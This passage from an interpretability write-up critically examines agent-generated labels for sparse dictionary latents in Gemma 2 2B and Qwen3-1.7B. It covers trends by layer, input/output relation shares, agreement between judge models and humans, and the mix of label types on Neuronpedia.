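Liu and colleagues also describe how the latents differ by layer. Layer 0 latents often capture word fragments, capital letters, punctuation or word forms, while those at layer 6 often capture associations between words. Layer 12 is a transition, where latents can have coherent functional labels but affect output tokens indirectly. Many latents at layer 18 have a more abstract meaning, and their labels improve a great deal over several rounds. Layer 24 latents are closest to the output and most often pass all the tests.

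This account is best treated as an informed impression, since it comes from reading the latents without counts. The printed examples are mostly consistent with it. The layer 0 examples include latents for "alone" and for Mswati III, the king of Swaziland, and the layer 24 examples include latents for game mechanics and legal citations.

For the 215 latents whose input and output labels both passed, Liu and colleagues used a language model to help sort the relationships between input and output into three kinds.

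| Relation | Share | Example | What activates it | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | Layer 24, latent 7800 | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different concepts with a supported link | 63.7% | Layer 12, latent 14100 | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established link | 7.0% | Layer 0, latent 2610 | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

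By this count, a label for one side accurately describes the other side for fewer than a third of the latents. Liu and colleagues report the shares only for all layers together. The share of Equivalent latents at each layer would show where input labels alone are most misleading.

The share of Shift latents is probably too high. The agent revises its functional labels until a judge accepts the link, and the model that sorts the latents receives both the finished label and the judge's reasons. Plausible links between two concepts are easy to write. For example, a layer 0 latent fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Liu and colleagues count this as a Shift because isolation evokes negative feelings, but another reader might well call it a Break.

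The line between Equivalent and Shift is also open to interpretation. Liu and colleagues count a layer 24 latent as a Shift because it fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes". That relationship does not seem very different from the one between construction materials and "mortar".

### Checks by another model and by people

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both writes and judges the labels, so its judgments might be biased in favour of its own labels. To check this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol also judge the final output and functional labels from the same evidence. The two models agreed on whether a label passed in 87.1% of cases for the Output score and 80.4% for the Functional score.

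Much of the 80.4% agreement between judges could be due to chance, because most refined labels pass. If each judge passed 80% of them independently, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The share of the 250 latents that pass all the tests also depends heavily on the required Functional score, and would fall from 80% to 16.4% if that score were raised from the usual 4 to 5.

Two of the researchers rated 40 latents without seeing the agent's scores or each other's ratings. Their judgments of which functional labels passed matched the agent's for 95.0% and 92.5% of the latents. They agreed on whether a latent was Equivalent, Shift or Break only 70% of the time (kappa = 0.58), so the exact shares in the table are uncertain.

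These checks support the final Functional scores in general, but not the trend by layer, because forty latents over five layers is only about eight per layer. Both checks also used final labels, while the differences in Output score were mostly in the initial labels, which only DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged. Boundary rejection depends less on a judge because the latent's real activations decide the result, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the prompts.

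### Results for Qwen3

Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers. They used 20 latents from each layer, taken from Qwen-Scope dictionaries with 32k latents. They ran the agent once from scratch and once with skills, which are notes on revisions that had worked for Gemma. Each cell shows the final score without skills, then with them.

| Layer | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Output score | Functional score |
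|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.446 / 0.475 | 3.20 / 3.30 |
| 7 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.176 / 0.327 | 3.15 / 3.20 |
| 14 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.518 / 0.535 | 3.10 / 3.25 |
| 21 | 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.371 / 0.506 | 2.80 / 3.55 |
| 27 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.573 / 0.605 | 3.35 / 3.60 |

The last layer again has the highest Output and Functional scores. Boundary rejection is lowest at layer 14 in both runs rather than falling steadily, and with skills it is the same at layer 27 as at layer 0. Activation coverage is highest at the first and last layers, while in Gemma's initial scores it was highest only at layer 0.

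Without skills, the Functional score is lowest at layer 21, three quarters of the way through the model, similar to the low value at layer 18 in Gemma. With skills, the same layer has the second-highest score. Since a few notes can close the gap, we can infer little about the layer itself from the low score.

These scores were measured after refinement, so they are not directly comparable with Gemma's initial scores. With only 20 latents per layer, the uneven values may also be partly due to chance. The Qwen results support strong output scores in the last layer, but they do not confirm the rest of the Gemma pattern.

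### Do label types on Neuronpedia vary by layer?

Liu and colleagues print Neuronpedia's labels next to their own for nine Shift latents. Five of the Neuronpedia labels, for latents at layers 0, 6 and 12, are of the type *oai_token-act-pair*, which uses activations alone. The other four, for latents at layers 18 and 24, are of the type *np_acts-logits-general*, which also uses promoted tokens. If the whole site follows this pattern, anyone comparing its labels by depth would also be comparing two labelling methods.

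A small check of the same dictionaries suggests that it does. For eight latents from layers 0 to 15, Neuronpedia lists only activation-based labels. Of eight latents from layers 16 to 24, seven also have at least one label that uses promoted tokens. The exception, latent 16047 at layer 23, has only an activation-based label.

These 16 latents are not a random sample, and Neuronpedia adds labels over time, so some early latents may have gained the newer type of label since. But the apparent boundary at layer 16 matches the one Lin used when he ran a new labelling prompt on this model's transcoders. A plausible explanation is that Neuronpedia ran the newer method on only the last ten layers here too.

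The same latent can get very different labels depending on the type of label. In these examples, GPT-4o mini wrote the older labels and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the newer ones.

| Layer and latent | Activations only | With promoted tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, latent 18 | "terms related to examination, treatment, and categorization" | "preceding nouns related to academic fields" | Neuronpedia |
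| 20, latent 2878 | "sequences of code or structured formatting elements" | "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" | Neuronpedia |
| 24, latent 15228 | "references to political figures and their actions" | "Follows "Trump", "Putin", or abbreviations" | Neuronpedia |
| 24, latent 16355 | "definitions and mathematical notation in text" | "Mathematical symbols and expressions" | Neuronpedia |

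The two labels for the last latent agree. For the other three, the newer labels describe a position relative to other words. Newer labels can also be more concrete, as with a third label for latent 15228, by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which reads "ordered, ordering, blamed, used". Mixing the two types of label could therefore hide a shift from words to topics or exaggerate a shift toward output roles. Both the explainer model and the evidence differ between the labels, so either could have caused the change in these examples.

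This does not affect Liu and colleagues' scores by layer, because their agent takes activating passages from Neuronpedia and writes its own labels. It probably doesn't affect Gur-Arieh and colleagues' layer results either. They took their MaxAct labels from Neuronpedia, but GPT-4o mini wrote those labels, and the researchers checked that a sample matched labels they had written themselves.

Anyone using Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 2B can avoid the problem by selecting only the activation-based type at every layer. Comparing suites is harder because the available label types can differ. For example, Neuronpedia lists only a newer-type label, "you genuinely", for one latent at layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, and only an older-type label, "code-related constructs and keywords", for one at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.
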